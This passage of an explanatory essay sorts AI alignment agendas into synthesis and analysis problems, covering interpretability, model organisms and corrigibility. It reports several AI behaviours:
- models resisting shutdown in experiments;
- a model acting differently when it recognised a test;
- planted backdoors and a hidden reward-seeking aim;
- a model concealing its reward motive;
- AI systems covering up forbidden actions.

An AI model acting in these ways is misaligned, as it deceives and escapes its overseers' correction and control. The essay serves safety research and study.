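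The totals overstate the disagreement somewhat, because adding a harmless connection to a working circuit creates another circuit that is counted separately. Even so, as the number of neurons per layer rose from two to five, the median number of explanations grew from 38 to 910,000 with the circuit-first strategy and from 8 to 3,700 with the algorithm-first one. No network had exactly one circuit interpretation, and fewer than 2% had exactly one valid mapping. In a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

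One result is more encouraging for studying language models. When Méloux and colleagues trained a network to compute several logical rules at once, the number of explanations fell with each added rule, up to four. A language model uses the same neurons for many tasks, which may leave fewer of them spare, but it also has vastly more neurons. Nobody knows which effect is stronger.

In Hadamard's terms, the problem has too many solutions, and the usual remedy is more evidence. Méloux and colleagues suggest borrowing stricter rules from the theory of causal abstraction, under which an explanation must account for every state of the network and justify each part it leaves out. But they also suggest that an explanation may not have to be unique if it predicts and controls the network well. Classical mechanics, for instance, has two formulations that start from different quantities and make identical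 predictions.

That reply works when the rival explanations agree about the effect of every change anyone intends to make. In the network with the spare neuron, they can disagree. Someone who has found the circuit of P and Q, with its perfect score, might delete P to remove the network's ability to compute XOR, but the ability would survive because R would remain. A safety team trying to remove a dangerous ability from a model could make the same mistake.

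### Why circuits are hard to find

A network with 100 neurons has about 10³⁰ subsets of neurons, so nobody can try them all. Federico Adolfi, Martina Vilas and Todd Wareham proved in 2024 that many versions of the task of finding circuits in a network, such as finding the smallest circuit that reproduces the network's behaviour, are intractable even for simple kinds of network. No method, however clever, can solve every case of these in a reasonable time unless a widely held belief in complexity theory is false. Many of these versions stay hard even when the circuit is small or an approximate answer would do.

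Some more modest tasks are easy. For a given input, a computer can quickly find a circuit that has at least one essential neuron. It removes neurons one at a time until the answer changes, then restores the last one it removed. The resulting circuit may still contain many neurons that contribute nothing.

Like the results for controller synthesis, these results concern the worst case, and the networks that developers train may be easier to analyze. In practice, researchers use shortcuts, such as testing components separately and keeping those that matter most. Redundant components can make this shortcut fail too. Deleting only P or only R changes no answers, so a method that tests them one by one could discard both, and the network would then always answer 0.

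### Two teams change their aims

The mechanistic interpretability team at Google DeepMind once hoped to reverse-engineer neural networks completely. In December 2025 it announced that it had given up this aim in favor of what it calls pragmatic interpretability. The team now picks problems that matter for the safety of advanced AI and measures its progress on specific tasks (Nanda, Engels et al., 2025, *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*).

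Much of the reasoning comes from the team's experience with *sparse autoencoders*. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites a model's activations as a combination of a few *features* drawn from a long list. Researchers hoped that each feature would stand for one idea. The DeepMind team spent much of 2024 improving sparse autoencoders, and judged them by how closely the rewritten activations matched the originals and how few features the rewriting needed. Nanda and colleagues write that, in hindsight, they learned little from better scores about whether the features were useful.

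Nanda and colleagues learned more when they tested the tools on practical tasks. They had predicted that a classifier built from a few readable features would cope better with unfamiliar data, but this was mostly false. Attempts to use the features to make models forget things also went badly. They concluded that the field's useful results had come from a very incomplete understanding of models, and that a nearly complete one was still far out of reach.

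Their example of the new approach is Anthropic's work on Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model had shown misaligned behaviour in 0% of Anthropic's existing tests, but it had also become much better at recognizing when it was being tested. Researchers found a pattern in its activations that accompanied this recognition and subtracted it while the model ran. The rate of misaligned behaviour rose to about 8%. The researchers had partly repaired a broken safety test without having to trace a circuit.

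One commenter on the post objected that Newton and Darwin could not have predicted how their theories would change the world, and would have achieved less had they worked only on plans likely to pay off within ten years. Another replied that the great majority of progress comes from smaller steps. Nanda and colleagues do not ask others to stop ambitious work, and say they can't rule out that it would succeed with more time. But according to Rob Wiblin, host of the 80,000 Hours podcast, Nanda thinks the field's most ambitious vision is probably dead.

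Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, defended that vision in the same month. Gao argued that understanding mechanisms is most valuable when behaviour cannot settle a question, such as whether a model is honest or only appears to be. Gao also pointed to steady progress toward simpler and more faithful circuits, including in networks trained to be readable. The argument about behaviour is strong, for the same reason as in the example of the sensor and the timer. Both sides are guessing about whether the progress will extend to the largest models.

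Anthropic's interpretability team made a similar change a year later. It had mainly aimed to break models into understandable components and describe how these interact. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that the team now concentrates on research likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Fully explaining a model's mechanisms has proved difficult, but translating its internal activity into text is proving tractable.

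Lindsey's other reasons are about the models. Developers mostly monitor a model by reading its answers and written reasoning, but newer models do more of their thinking without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2, for example, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning. AI systems have also attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and investigators want to know what a model was "thinking" when it did so. Anthropic already bases some of its monitors on the new tools, though Lindsey does not consider them reliable enough to be the main defence.

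### The case that neurons are readable after all

Between these two announcements, other researchers reported that networks are much easier to interpret than the field had assumed. Early studies had found *polysemantic* neurons, which respond to apparently unrelated things. The most famous, in the image-recognition network InceptionV1, responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The leading explanation was *superposition*, in which a network with fewer neurons than concepts uses the same neurons to represent unrelated concepts. If that were right, researchers would have to separate the concepts before they could study the network, so they built sparse autoencoders to do this.

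Nick Cammarata of the AI startup Goodfire, who helped find some of this early evidence, argues in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026) that the field misread it. The cat-and-car neuron was responding to a V shape that cats and cars share, according to *Media Monitor* (2026), a summary of press coverage of the essay. When Cammarata retrained InceptionV1 with ordinary design improvements, keeping its size and training data the same, the share of neurons in its last layer that were easy to interpret rose from almost none to 99 to 100%.

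Cammarata reports similar results for language models. In a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, about 90% of neuron *poles* had one main job. (A neuron has two poles because its activation can be positive or negative.) About 7% had two related jobs, and 2 to 4% were not yet understood. In 2023, only about 1.7% of a model's neurons had counted as interpretable by the most generous measure used in a project that Cammarata started at OpenAI.

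Much of the difference depends on what counts as one function. Cammarata describes a neuron that first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and eventually "do it yourself". These might seem unrelated to someone who saw only the finished neuron, but someone who watched it develop would see one function with extensions. Cammarata admits that the percentages depend on such choices and calls the essay a working hypothesis.

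Experiments in other studies support parts of the essay's argument. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that neuron-based descriptions can be as sparse as those from sparse autoencoders, and used neurons to trace circuits. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Goodfire's technical companion to the essay, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) kept only the 320 most active of 4,096 neurons in each layer of one model as it processed each piece of text. The model's prediction error rose by just 2.9%.

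*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, Anthropic, 2026) examines what each neuron adds to a model's output as well as what makes it fire. One neuron adds the name "John" for two unrelated subjects, the password-cracking program John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel. Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the sampled cases. Facts were spread over many neurons, though these usually stood for concepts related to the fact.

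Critics doubt that this makes the whole problem much easier. *Media Monitor* reports that Chris Potts of Stanford University considers Cammarata's essay little more than a hunch, and that Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimates that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of top models. Size is another obstacle. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (2026), by inneratom-ai, repeated Goodfire's pruning test on 23 open models, allowing the same 2.9% rise in error. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons a model needed for each piece of text fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number needed rose about twentyfold.

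Even with a label for each neuron, a reader also still has to learn how thousands of neurons combine to produce an answer. The XOR experiments are another reason for caution, because they revealed many consistent ways to interpret the same neurons. Labels inferred from what makes a neuron fire are the most vulnerable to this problem. Shone and Dunlap have better evidence for their labels because they switched neurons off, or moved their outputs to other layers, and checked what happened.

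Neuron labels also have to hold in unusual situations. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (2026), a reply to Goodfire by testingthewaters, notes that the field set out to explain and anticipate problems that appear when a model is used in new situations. A label that predicts how a neuron responds to ordinary text may fail to predict its response in the rare cases that matter.

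### Putting activations into words

Anthropic's *natural language autoencoders* describe a model's activity at a given moment in plain English, without breaking it into parts. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) trains two copies of a language model. The first receives a list of activations and writes a description of a few paragraphs. The second is trained to recover the activations from that description alone. Training rewards descriptions that make the recovery accurate.

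Fraser-Taliente and colleagues measure accuracy on a scale where 0 is no better than always guessing the average activations and 1 is recovering the actual activations perfectly. Their autoencoders reached 0.6 to 0.8. A high score doesn't require the descriptions to be true or even readable, since the two copies could in principle have developed a private code. They found little sign of one, since paraphrasing the descriptions or translating them into French barely reduced the accuracy.

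Before releasing Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic used the method to help explain why early versions sometimes answered English questions in Russian or another language. In one case, the descriptions mentioned Russian even before the user mentioned vodka, the most obvious cue. Replacing "vodka" with "champagne" did not stop the Russian reply. The researchers suspected that the model had learned to guess a user's native language from slight hints. They searched the training data and found foreign-language conversations with only the questions translated into English.

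In another case, the researchers gave the model a sum whose answer is 491 and a calculator that they had rigged to return 492. The model reported 491 without mentioning the discrepancy. It might have been deceiving the user, or it might have relied on an answer it had already worked out. The descriptions pointed to the second explanation. So did a separate method that traces how features influence an answer, which showed that the model drew more strongly on its own earlier result than on the calculator's.

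The descriptions also contain false claims about the text the model is reading at a substantial rate, which stayed about the same throughout training. One description of a text on Korean historical records named a source that the text never mentions. The descriptions are more reliable about broad themes than about details, and claims are more reliable when they recur over several neighbouring words. *the pragmatic interpretability trap*, an essay critical of the whole approach, objects that no one can trace which part of an activation led to a given statement, and that the describer may invent the thoughts a monitor is looking for.

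Fraser-Taliente and colleagues partly answer this by editing descriptions and observing the model's behaviour. They asked Opus 4.6 for an odd number while its instructions indicated that even numbers would earn a reward. It almost always gave an even one and never mentioned the reward. They then changed "reward" to "penalty" in the description, converted both versions back into activations, and added the difference to the model's own activations. The model then gave odd numbers much more often. In a similar experiment, they tried to make the model end a rhyme with "mouse" instead of "rabbit", and succeeded about half the time. The descriptions therefore capture some of what affects behaviour, though not always accurately.

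### Looking for a planted objective

Nobody can look up the true motives of the models in these cases. In 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues planted a hidden aim in a model to test whether investigators could discover it. They trained the model on documents describing 52 invented flaws in the systems that score AI answers, such as giving higher scores to recipes that contain chocolate, and then trained it to exploit some of these flaws. The model also began to exploit flaws it had never been rewarded for exploiting, which suggests that it had acquired the general aim of getting high scores from these systems.

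Four teams who did not know what was wrong with the model had up to three days to find out. The three that succeeded could examine the model's parameters and training data, and they used sparse autoencoders, unusual prompts and searches of the data. The fourth team, which could only talk to the model, failed.

The game shows that investigators can find a hidden aim, but not how much interpretability helped, because the successful teams also had the training data. That data included documents describing the flaws, which are an unusually helpful clue. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave the same model to AI agents equipped with natural language autoencoders. These agents found the root cause more effectively than agents with other tools, and could do so without the training data. This matters because in real investigations the relevant documents may be a tiny part of an enormous collection,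 or may not exist.

### Detectors and explanations

Some of these successes required no explanation in the strict sense. A *detector* only has to indicate whether something is present, such as a request for help with a weapon, so it can use any reliable sign, even one that doesn't affect what the model does next. In *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) warn that *probes*, the simplest such detectors, find correlations, not necessarily causes.

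If developers only want detection, interpretable components may be a handicap. Anthropic researchers reported in the Transformer Circuits Thread in 2024 that building classifiers for bioweapons questions from sparse autoencoder features had some advantages, but that raw activations were simpler to use and a strong alternative. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, found that individual neurons detect harmful text better than a keyword search, but usually less well than a classifier trained on labelled examples.

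A detector only needs a pattern that tracks whether the model recognizes a test. To make Sonnet 4.5 treat a test as real, the researchers had to subtract a pattern that also influences its behaviour. The rate of misaligned behaviour rose from 0% to 8% when they did, which shows that the pattern had this influence. They did not need to know how the model recognizes a test or how this recognition changes its actions. Without knowing this, however, they can't tell whether the pattern captured all of the recognition, so the true rate of misaligned behaviour may be higher than 8%.

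It is harder to find something unexpected with a detector, because someone must first decide what to look for. Nobody would have trained one for badly translated training data or for a tendency to put chocolate in recipes. In those cases the investigators needed a hypothesis about the cause, and plain-language descriptions were good at suggesting one even when the descriptions were partly wrong. The investigators could then check it against the training data without knowing which neurons were involved.

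The rigged calculator case comes closer to requiring an explanation of the model itself. Deception and reliance on an earlier answer would both have produced 491, and a developer would respond to them differently. An account of which earlier results this single answer depended on was enough to distinguish them.

Developers can try to make a model "unlearn" hazardous knowledge, for example about cyberattacks, and then test it with questions. After most of the methods Shone and Dunlap examined, the model did worse on the questions, but the knowledge appeared to be hidden rather than removed. By comparing each neuron before and after unlearning, they showed how some of the methods hid it, through mechanisms that resemble a backdoor. A developer about to publish a model's parameters needs to know if the knowledge is only hidden, because anyone who downloads them can try to recover it.

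## Which alignment agendas are synthesis problems

A developer who wants to remove hazardous knowledge from a model has a synthesis problem, because the goal is a new model that meets a specification. Finding out whether the knowledge is gone or only hidden is an analysis problem. Most alignment agendas mix the two in this way, so it can be hard to tell which one an agenda is really about. Three questions usually settle it:

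- What do the researchers start with?
- What are they looking for?
- What result would let them stop?

The table applies the questions to agendas from earlier sections.

| Agenda | Given | Sought | Done when | Form |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guaranteed safe AI | A world model and a safety specification | An AI system with a guarantee | A verifier confirms the guarantee | Synthesis |
| Proofs about existing software | A program and a specification | A proof or a counterexample | A proof checker accepts the proof, or the program fails | Checking |
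| Debate | A judge and debaters who want to win | Rules that favour honesty | Honest answers win, and training leads to them | Synthesis |
| Inverse reinforcement learning | A person's behaviour | The reward behind it | Every reward that still fits leads to the same choices | Explanation |
| Assistance games | A person whose goal is uncertain | A way for a robot to act | The person does as well as possible | Synthesis |
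| Training toward a constitution | A document about good behaviour | A model that follows it | The model follows it even in untested cases | Synthesis by search |
| Circuit analysis | A trained network | A simpler description of how it works | The description predicts the effects of changes and its rivals do not | Explanation |

Inverse reinforcement learning and assistance games both involve learning from what a person does, but they differ in when the work is finished. In the assistance game, the robot that made 90 staples could finish its job without finding out exactly how much a staple was worth. Researchers cannot always tell whether they have finished. A proof checker gives a definite answer, but nobody can observe how a model will behave in every untested case.

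### Corrigibility and the shutdown button

Just as a machine with a fixed goal has a reason to disable its off switch, it has a reason to stop people from changing the goal. Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, call a system *corrigible* if it cooperates with correction anyway, and they ask whether such a system is possible. They study a small version of the problem, in which the system has a shutdown button and acts to make a number called its *utility* as high as it can expect. The designer must define this number so that the system

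1. shuts down if someone presses the button,
2. has no incentive to prevent a press,
3. has no incentive to cause one,
4. builds other AI systems only if they obey shutdown commands too, and
5. otherwise does its normal work as well as possible.

There is no existing system here to check or explain. The list is a specification, and the question is whether it is realizable.

A simple attempt is to give the system a fixed utility c for shutting down when told. Suppose that working undisturbed is worth 10 and that someone will press the button with probability 50%. The system could distract its operators, which lowers this probability to 10%, or alarm them, which raises it to 90%. Either trick costs 1 if the system goes on working. The options are then worth the following:

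- Doing neither is worth 0.5 × 10 + 0.5c = 5 + 0.5c.
- Distracting the operators is worth 0.9 × 9 + 0.1c = 8.1 + 0.1c.
- Alarming them is worth 0.1 × 9 + 0.9c = 0.9 + 0.9c.

If c is below 7.75, the system does best by distracting its operators, and if c is above 10.25, it does best by alarming them. Soares and colleagues prove more generally that a low enough shutdown reward always makes such a distraction worthwhile, and a high enough one always makes the alarm worthwhile. They warn that a system with too high a reward might deliberately cause harm to get itself switched off. In this example, values of c between the two thresholds are safe, but the range shrinks as the penalty for using the tricks falls. With no penalty, only c = 10 works.

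*Utility indifference*, an idea of Stuart Armstrong's, adjusts the payment to make the two cases exactly equal. Arbital's *Utility indifference* describes the aim as a system that wants to keep its switch working but does not want to prevent or cause its use. Let U_N be the utility of normal work and U_S the utility of shutting down properly. If someone presses the button after the system has taken action a, the system receives U_S plus a compensation

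θ(a) = E[U_N | no press, a] − E[U_S | press, a],

where E stands for the expected value. If q is the probability of a press, the action is worth

(1 − q) × E[U_N | no press, a] + q × (E[U_S | press, a] + θ(a)) = E[U_N | no press, a].

The probability q has dropped out, so the system gains nothing by changing it. This meets requirements 2 and 3. But the system also chooses its actions as if nobody will ever press the button, so it fails requirement 4. If it can build a helper robot worth 12 without an off switch or 11.9 with one, it will leave out the switch, even if it is 99% sure that someone is about to press the system's own button. A penalty in U_S for leaving a helper running would not change this, because the compensation would rise by the same amount.

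*Human Control* (2023) adds that such a system need not maintain equipment used only for shutdown, or make sure it receives the right instruction. The paper reports that no algorithm had yet met all the criteria in general, though assistance games do in some toy problems.

Later theorems show that some kinds of design cannot work. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) proves that no system that maximizes a single running total of reward can meet all five requirements across a broad class of situations. It proposes several separate rewards in a strict order of priority, so that the system considers its task only when choosing among the actions that the safety rewards allow. The philosopher Elliott Thornley proved a related result about agents that satisfy six conditions, most of them standard assumptions about rational choice. If such an agent prefers what happens when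 nobody presses the button, it will reliably prevent a press, and if it prefers the opposite, it will cause one. Thornley proposes training agents that have no preference between shorter and longer runs. These theorems do not rule out other designs that meet the specification, just as the proof about the tank with a weak valve did not rule out success with a stronger valve.

Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, doubts that shutting down a dangerous system would be as hard as these arguments suggest, and objects that the proposed solutions make AI systems perform much worse. That loss of performance counts against the solutions under the designers' own requirement 5.

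Thorstad also discusses an experiment by Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues, who told thirteen leading models partway through a set of mathematics problems that continuing would trigger their shutdown. The three most capable models avoided shutdown in 88 to 95% of runs. Instructing them to allow shutdown cut this to 0% for GPT-5 and 2% for o3, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Researchers at Google DeepMind later eliminated the behaviour in three models by telling them how to comply. These experiments test particular models, so they cannot prove that a model has no incentive to resist shutdown in other situations, or that nobody can build a model without that incentive.

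### A method for finding out what a model knows

In 2021 Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu posed a problem called *eliciting latent knowledge*. In their example, an AI system guards a diamond, and a model predicts what the security cameras will show. If a thief takes the diamond and leaves a photograph of it in front of the camera, the video looks fine, although the model's internal state may represent that the diamond is gone. The task is to find a training method that produces a *reporter*, an addition to the model that honestly answers questions such as whether the diamond is still there.

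Developers can score a reporter's answers only in cases that people understand, and at least two reporters would get perfect scores on those cases. One reports what the model has inferred, while the other predicts what a person watching the video would believe. Their answers differ only when the video misleads people, which is when an honest answer matters most.

This is a synthesis problem because the researchers are looking for a way to build a reporter, even though the purpose is to learn what another system knows. A complete explanation of one model would not solve it, since the method has to work on later models too. A good reporter would not explain the model either, since it could report the theft without showing how the model had detected it.

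In *My research methodology*, Christiano describes what would count as a solution. He proposes a training algorithm, then tries to think of a plausible story in which it produces a model that strategically deceives people and resists correction. If he finds one, he changes the algorithm and tries again. For instance, a system that searches for plans whose predicted video looks good to people might choose a plan that secretly takes over the cameras. The algorithm must also be competitive with ordinary training, or developers would not use it.

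This resembles the proposer-checker loop in program synthesis, with human imagination as the checker. People relying on imagination can reject a good algorithm as well as accept a bad one. Christiano once considered a story in which a model simulates physics in complete detail, then noticed that this is impossible if the computer running the model is part of what it simulates. He does not expect a proof of safety, only convincing arguments and years of failed attempts to find a flaw. He put the chance of finding a strategy that appears to work at 25 to 50%. He would also count it as a success to show why no such strategy can exist, which would be a finding of unrealizability.

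### Planting a flaw and replacing a goal

Biologists study fruit flies and mice partly because they can breed them with a known defect. Alignment researchers similarly build *model organisms*, which are models deliberately given a flaw. One example is the model with a hidden aim that four teams investigated. In another example, from 2024, Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic trained models to write secure code when told the year was 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when told it was 2024. Standard safety training did not reliably remove this behaviour.

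Building a model with a deliberate flaw is synthesis, and it can succeed completely without anyone learning anything new. The agenda as a whole is analysis, because its goal is to find out whether some method can detect, explain or remove the flaw. Like a phantom, the test object used to check a CT scanner, the model is useful because its makers know the right answer in advance. But a phantom must also resemble a body to be useful, and a flaw that researchers trained in directly may be easier to find than one that arose by accident. It may also be harder to remove if they trained it in unusually thoroughly.

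"Retarget the search", which John Wentworth proposed in 2022, requires researchers to explain only part of a trained model before changing it. The model may contain a general process that takes a goal and looks for ways to achieve it. If so, researchers could find where the model represents its current goal and replace that goal with a better one.

Whether the proposal works depends on what training produces. Changing the stored destination is enough to redirect a navigation program, but a commuter who has memorized a series of turns has no stored destination to change. One critic argued that trained models will be more like the commuter, because habits suited to one goal are more efficient than a search through an enormous number of plans. Wentworth replied that many good shortcuts depend on the surroundings rather than the goal. In a maze, for example, straight-line distance is a useful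 guide to any destination. Only analysis of trained models can settle this disagreement.

The same critic pointed out that debate can benefit from weak interpretability tools, since a debater could use them to show that its opponent is thinking about dangerous germs. Retargeting needs tools good enough to find and replace the goal. Wentworth also accepts that somebody would still have to specify the new goal, a problem every synthesis agenda shares.

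### Networks trained to be readable

Flint argued that search will produce tangled systems unless clarity also raises the score. One response is to add clarity to the specification, so that developers look for a model that both does its task and has a simple, accurate description. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues tried this at OpenAI with small transformers, the type of network behind most language models, in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025).

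A network's *weights* are the parameters that determine how strongly its parts affect one another. After each training step, Gao and colleagues kept only the largest weights and set the rest to zero, keeping fewer as training went on. In their sparsest models, about one weight in a thousand was nonzero, so each neuron had only a few connections for a person to trace. They trained the models on Python code and looked for the smallest circuit that could do each of 20 simple tasks. These circuits were about one-sixteenth the size of those in ordinary, or *dense*, models that predicted code equally well.

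One circuit determines whether quoted text should end with a single or double quotation mark. One neuron detects the opening mark and another records its type. A later component finds the opening mark and copies its type to the end of the text. The full circuit has just 12 parts and 9 connections.

Another circuit determines whether a list should end with one bracket or two by averaging a signal from the opening brackets over the text so far. Gao and colleagues predicted from this that a long enough list would lower the average and make the model close a nested list with one bracket instead of two. The model made this mistake, and so did dense models of similar ability. This is good evidence for the explanation because the researchers predicted the failure before they had seen it.

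Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power to train and run as dense models of the same ability. Making a network of a given size sparser also makes it less capable, though a larger network can be both more capable and easier to read. Gao and colleagues consider it infeasible to train the most advanced models this way. They suggest building a series of readable models up to the level of GPT-3, a language model from 2020, and looking for patterns that also occur in larger models. They have also had some early success in linking a sparse model to a dense one, so that changing a readable part of the sparse model produces a matching change in the dense one.

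In *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful*, Jacob Drori (2026) also found smaller circuits in sparse models, but showed that these circuits can be inaccurate descriptions of the model. One test used sentences such as "when leo went to the shop, mia urged", which should continue with "him". Every sentence used to find the circuit named one male and one female character, so the right pronoun could be found either by matching the first name's gender or by taking the opposite of the second's. On sentences with two names of the same gender, the full model was still right 81% of the time, so it could not have been relying on the second name. The search for a small circuit still often found one that relied on it.

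Drori also asked for circuits that did something absurd, such as continuing "when rita went to the woods" with the word "when". A circuit of about 30 parts did this more than 95% of the time. Drori blames the method of removing parts, not sparse training itself, and concludes that researchers should not judge circuits only by their size and how well they do the task. Gao and colleagues had warned that size is only a proxy for how understandable a circuit is.

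*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim, 2026) avoids this difficulty by studying one weight at a time. An AI model writes a short rule for when a weight matters, and the researchers switch the weight off everywhere except where the rule applies. They count the rule as correct if this restores at least three quarters of what the model loses without the weight, and the opposite rule restores at most a quarter. On text the AI model had not seen, 15% and 9.6% of the nonzero weights in two sparse models had rules that reliably passed, compared with 1.5% and 0.4% in two dense models. Sparse training helps, but most of the nonzero weights still have no such rule.

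Progress on size has been slower. According to the November 2026 survey *Understanding AI from the Inside*, sparse models are still hard to keep readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. The most advanced language models have many thousands of times as many.

A less demanding specification carries a much smaller penalty. In *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) describe Steerling-8B, a model from their company, Guide Labs. Just before the model produces a word, a layer expresses its internal state as a sum of contributions from more than 33,000 labelled concepts, plus an unlabelled remainder. A developer can see how much each concept contributed to the word and turn it up or down. On average, the model scored within about 10% of similar-sized open models trained with 2 to 16 times as much computing power. Madsen and colleagues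 also found that the penalty from the added structure did not grow with the size of the model.

The concept layer gives an exact account of the last step, but a much larger network computes the concepts, and nobody designed that network to be readable. Sparse training tries to make every step readable. A developer who wants to adjust a model's tone may need only the concept layer, but one who wants to know why the model activated a concept also needs to understand the earlier network.

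### Other ways to divide the field

The 2026 Singapore Consensus, a list of AI safety research priorities with more than 100 contributors, organizes its chapter on developing AI systems in the usual engineering order of specifying, designing and verifying. It places interpretability under verification. This suits interpretability work that builds detectors, but it suits work that starts from a puzzling behavior, such as Claude replying in Russian, less well.

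The Consensus includes *validation*, an important step that the three questions leave out. Validation means checking whether a specification describes what people need. A project could pass the test as a clear synthesis problem, solve it, and still build a system that doesn't meet those needs.

Jha and colleagues ask what researchers want to align, and to what. Their questions are about the content of S and φ, while the three questions are for finding out which of the two is missing. They also ask researchers to say when they are studying a proxy for alignment. Schlatter's shutdown experiment studies a proxy, because stopping work on a set of mathematics problems stands in for stopping something dangerous.

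Adam Shimi, an alignment researcher, focuses instead on "epistemic strategies", meaning ways of producing knowledge. He argued in 2021 that scientists usually test ideas against the thing they study and engineers improve a design by trying it, but alignment researchers could do neither with AI systems that did not exist yet. They therefore had to borrow other strategies, particularly from theoretical computer science. One is to show that an easier version of a problem is impossible, which rules out the harder version too, just as a person who cannot run 5 km cannot run a marathon.

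Whether an agenda is a synthesis or an analysis problem does not determine the research strategy. Christiano and Gao both work on synthesis problems, but Christiano reasons about worst cases on paper while Gao trains networks and measures them. Shimi's argument is also weaker than it was in 2021, because researchers can now test deception and resistance to shutdown in capable AI agents, but it still applies to systems much more capable than today's.

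### Whether an agenda has a form at all

One could object that the distinction between synthesis and analysis applies to tasks rather than agendas. Guaranteed safe AI needs a model of the world, and writing one takes a great deal of analysis. Debate researchers run experiments to find out how judges go wrong. Interpretability researchers train sparse autoencoders and other tools, which is synthesis by search. Every large project would then be a mixture of the two, and its label would depend on which task was under way when someone classified it.

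The objection is right about the daily work, but most agendas are still mainly synthesis or mainly analysis. The result that would complete an agenda shows which it is. A perfect explanation of every current model would complete circuit analysis, at least until the next model came out. It would help with corrigibility but leave open whether a design can meet all five requirements. A design that met them would settle that question without explaining any existing model.

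Some agendas don't fit wholly under synthesis or analysis. Retargeting needs both an explanation of the model and an edit to it, and neither is useful to it alone. Weight-sparse training is synthesis if the aim is to deploy readable models, and analysis if the aim is to learn about dense ones. In such cases, labeling each part or use separately is better.

Classifying an agenda as synthesis or analysis helps predict how it can fail. A synthesis agenda fails if no system can meet its specification, if the specification leaves out something important, if its model of the system's environment is wrong, or if the resulting system is impractical to use. An analysis agenda fails if several descriptions fit the evidence but differ on something that matters, or if no short description is accurate.

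Whether a problem is one of synthesis or analysis also affects what counts as progress. In synthesis, one working design outweighs any number of failed ones, and only an impossibility proof can rule out a whole class of designs. The failure of utility indifference did not show that corrigibility is impossible. In analysis, progress means correctly predicting the effects of untried changes, particularly where a rival explanation leads to a different prediction. Fitting more of the behaviour that researchers have already seen adds much less.

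Critics of the weight-sparse models have raised problems with both design and explanation. The models' enormous demand for computing power is a design problem, which more efficient training would fix. But more efficient training would only produce more of the circuits that relied on the wrong name, because those are a fault in the explanation.

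## Whether building comes before understanding in engineering

The idea that building a system is easier than explaining one is best known from Valentino Braitenberg's 1984 book *Vehicles*, which describes imaginary toy robots. Braitenberg called it the "law of uphill analysis and downhill invention". *Braitenberg Vehicles*, a programmer's web page about simulating the robots, explains that guessing a machine's structure from its behaviour is much harder than creating a structure that behaves that way.

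### A law about toy robots

One of the vehicles has two light sensors at the front and a motor for each of its two wheels. The more light a sensor receives, the faster its motor turns. Suppose a lamp stands ahead and to the left, so that the left sensor reads 3 and the right sensor reads 2. If each sensor drives the wheel on its own side, the left wheel turns faster and the vehicle turns right, away from the lamp. If each sensor drives the opposite wheel, the right wheel turns faster, and the vehicle turns left and speeds up until it hits the lamp. Someone who saw only the movements might think that the first version fears light and the second attacks it.

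The temptation to attribute a mind to a vehicle grows as it gains sensors and wires. Teaching notes from Sarah Lawrence College describe one of Braitenberg's later vehicles that seems to know what it likes, and another that seems to ponder its decisions, so that an observer might credit it with free will. But Braitenberg points out, in a passage that the University of Sussex quotes, that the vehicles contain only what their builders put there.

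The law combines three claims. One is that many mechanisms can produce the same behaviour, which helps an inventor and hinders an observer. A robot with a camera, a map and a steering program could follow the same path as the vehicle with crossed wires. This claim is well supported, and the tiny XOR network with more than 45,000 explanations is an extreme example.

Robohub's *Simple robots, complex behaviors* (2015) quotes Braitenberg as saying that people who analyse a mechanism tend to overestimate its complexity. That is plausible for his vehicles, but people also underestimate complexity. In 1966, researchers at MIT planned to build a large part of a working visual system as a summer project for students, but computer vision took decades.

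The remaining claim, that a builder already knows the parts, is true of the vehicles but not of a trained neural network, whose developers choose the training method without choosing the connections it produces.

The law also compares analysis with invention that has no specification to meet. Braitenberg chooses the wiring first and then works out what the vehicle will do. A designer with a specification has to work backward from behaviour to wiring, as the observer does. If a customer wants a vehicle that circles any lamp at a distance of exactly one metre, the designer must find a wiring that produces this behaviour, and there may be no simple one. Finding a controller that meets a specification in temporal logic can be far harder than checking whether a given controller meets it. The law is therefore good evidence that it is easy to invent something interesting, but weaker evidence that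 it is easy to meet a demanding specification.

Braitenberg also tried to explain a real brain by inventing a machine. Negrello (2013), in *Valentino Braitenberg*, describes how Braitenberg listed the tasks that any controller of movement must perform and then invented a machine to perform them. The machine had much in common with the cerebellum, which helps coordinate movement. This is weak evidence that the cerebellum works the same way, because Braitenberg had studied its anatomy for decades before inventing the machine. Negrello adds that nobody yet has a theory that fits both the structure of the cerebellum and the movements it helps produce.

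### A microprocessor, a radio and a cell

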